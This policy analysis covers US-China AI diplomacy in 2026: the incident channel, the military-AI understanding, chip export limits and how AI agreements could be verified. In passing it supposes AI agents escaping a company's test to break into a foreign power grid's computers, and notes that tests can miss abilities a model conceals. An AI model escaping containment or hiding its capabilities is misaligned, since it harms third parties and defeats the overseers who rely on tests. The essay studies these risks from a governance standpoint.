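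Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the United States and China had signed nothing on AI by September. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier talks had turned into exchanges of grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes. He adds that Chinese state media had accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

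Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced more. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed to hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

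The incident channel is the most useful of these ideas. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick, credible warning could prevent that. But the channel would require both governments to learn of embarrassing failures quickly from their own companies and to admit them.

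### What the two sides reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. On television the next day, Bessent called their agreement on military AI one of the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Other reports mentioned "minimum guardrails" for AI.

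Neither subject appears in China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to strengthen coordination on AI safety and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi had used almost the same words about human control in Washington two months earlier. When CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared just after the summit, the White House had not yet published its own account.

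| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | People control the decision to use them | The same | A statement by both presidents, without inspections |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence", the White House's term | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | An agreement to talk, with an exchange due in November |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Not operational in mid-November |
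| Military AI, November 2026 | People involved in major military decisions | Not mentioned | No public definition or procedure |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Reported in the press | Not mentioned | Not described in China's account |

Bessent may be right despite China's silence, because official readouts are short and selective, and human involvement in military decisions fits Xi's general position. But an agreement that only one side describes is weak, since the other can later deny it or explain it differently.

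Bessent also gave two versions of the understanding. He said that people should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that nobody should launch a *major* military operation without a person. A drone strike on a single vehicle would fall under the first version but probably not the second. "Involved" is unclear as well, since an officer who approves 200 targets in a minute is involved in the decision but has hardly considered it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

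The incident channel had made little visible progress either. VOA (2026) reported in the week of the summit that the channel was not yet operating and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said the two sides would use the APEC talks to work out how to warn each other and to share ways of testing advanced systems. After the meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* still described the channel as an agreement in principle whose scope was unclear. Neither Xinhua's readout nor Bessent's reported comments mention a November session of the AI dialogue.

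### Rivalry

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on chip exports. Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips have been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. CNA reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures.

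American policy has not always been strict. Trump put off tougher limits before his trip, and he suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few of the less advanced H200 chips they can already buy under licence, because China is trying to develop its own.

The day before the chip rule, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The partners are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The ten countries promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry depends on. China's foreign ministry responded that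 it opposed closed and exclusive groups.

The declaration shows that governments can coordinate on AI quickly when they see a common commercial and security interest. Some of this coordination could also help with safety, since a stolen model is dangerous no matter who has it. But the published extracts contain no request for signatories to restrain their own developers. Trust is also limited within the group. Singapore signed the declaration and was then on the list of countries that need licences.

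Domino Theory reports that some experts think AI safety talks with China need strong chip controls, while others think the United States would have to relax them. One suggested bargain is "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease the controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. But it could not take the chips back if China broke those commitments, and at present it might not know if China had broken them.

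Trump also told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation. Yet he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. These statements are compatible if he would accept a deal with China but not an international regulator.

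That would fit his plans for the G20, the group of large economies that the United States chairs in 2026. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported in September that Washington intended to press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The leaders do not meet until 14 and 15 December, in Miami, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists deregulation, energy and technological innovation as the summit's main subjects, so a strong safety agreement is unlikely. However, Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that the United States and China both signed a set of principles on emerging technologies at an earlier G20 meeting in North Carolina.

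Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, see the United States and China beginning to agree that AI safety matters. Any such agreement has led to little so far. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University explained to ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a means of competing with each other. The politics may soon become harder. The countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and one analyst told CNA he expected relations to worsen once the new Congress meets.

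### Why verification matters

Verification means checking what others train and deploy. Two older treaties show why it matters. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The treaty gave nobody the power to inspect that programme, whereas the later Chemical Weapons Convention has an international body whose inspectors visit declared sites.

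In the pace-or-race game, whether a penalty for racing works depends on how likely racing is to be detected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, a penalty of more than 2 points is enough to make both sides pace if detection is certain. If the penalty is 3 points but detection is uncertain, the expected penalty, which is 3 multiplied by the probability of detection, must still exceed 2.

- With an 80% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 2.4, so pacing is always better.
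- With a 50% chance, it is 1.5, so pacing is better only if the other side is more likely than not to pace.
- With a 20% chance, it is 0.6, so racing is always better.

No court can impose such a penalty on the United States or China. If one of them cheated, the other would probably respond by giving up its own restraint or imposing sanctions. That threat deters cheating only if the cheating would be detected before it produced a decisive lead.

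### What current methods can detect

Training a frontier AI model requires thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes verification easier, but the finished model fits on a few storage drives, which makes it harder.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres and roughly how much power they use | Whether they are training a model or serving customers |
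| Chip sales and customs records | How many advanced chips a country has bought openly | Smuggled, rented and domestically made chips |
| Timed signals to chips | How far away a chip can be | What the chip is computing |
| Inspections of data centres | Which jobs ran there, if the records are genuine | Work at undeclared sites |
| Tests of models | Some dangerous abilities | Abilities a model conceals, and models nobody submits |
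| Informants and intelligence | Secret projects | Projects with no informant |

A ban on large training runs could be set at 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold that several countries already use. An H100, the chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second during training. Reaching the threshold would therefore take one chip 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 29,000 chips 100 days. With cooling, those 29,000 chips would use roughly 40 megawatts. A satellite can find a building that houses that many chips, but many ordinary data centres use as much power.

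Detecting training runs becomes harder as training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, a developer could build an equally capable model after two years with about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts. That run would fall below a fixed threshold, and a lower threshold would cover many more sites. Splitting a run among several data centres would also make it harder to notice.

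Timed signals could help track chips. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted server sends a chip a signal and receives a reply within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia is no longer there, but not that a Chinese company is renting it from abroad, which the November rule is meant to prevent.

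Inspectors would learn more if chips kept reliable records of what they computed. Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that chips store occasional snapshots of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1% of the chips at a site had been used for forbidden training, the probability that a random sample of *n* chips included at least one of them would be about 1 − 0.99^*n*, or 95% for 300 chips. But most chips now in use were not built to keep such records, and sampling can't find undeclared sites.

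Limits on how companies use their own models are even harder to verify. Compliance with a rule like Amodei's waiting period depends on what a developer does internally with an unreleased model. The public learned of the July attack on Hugging Face because Hugging Face disclosed it. Embedded evaluators could observe internal use, but neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's inspectors that much access to its most valuable technology. They might accept inspectors from a neutral country, or equipment that reports only whether a developer has followed the rule, but both sides would have to trust that equipment.

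An incident channel needs less verification than a limit on training, because a government can often check a warning against what it sees on its own networks. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI would need much more verification. An outsider who examined a weapon after a strike could not tell whether an officer had weighed the decision or simply pressed a button, and a software update can remove a requirement for human approval.
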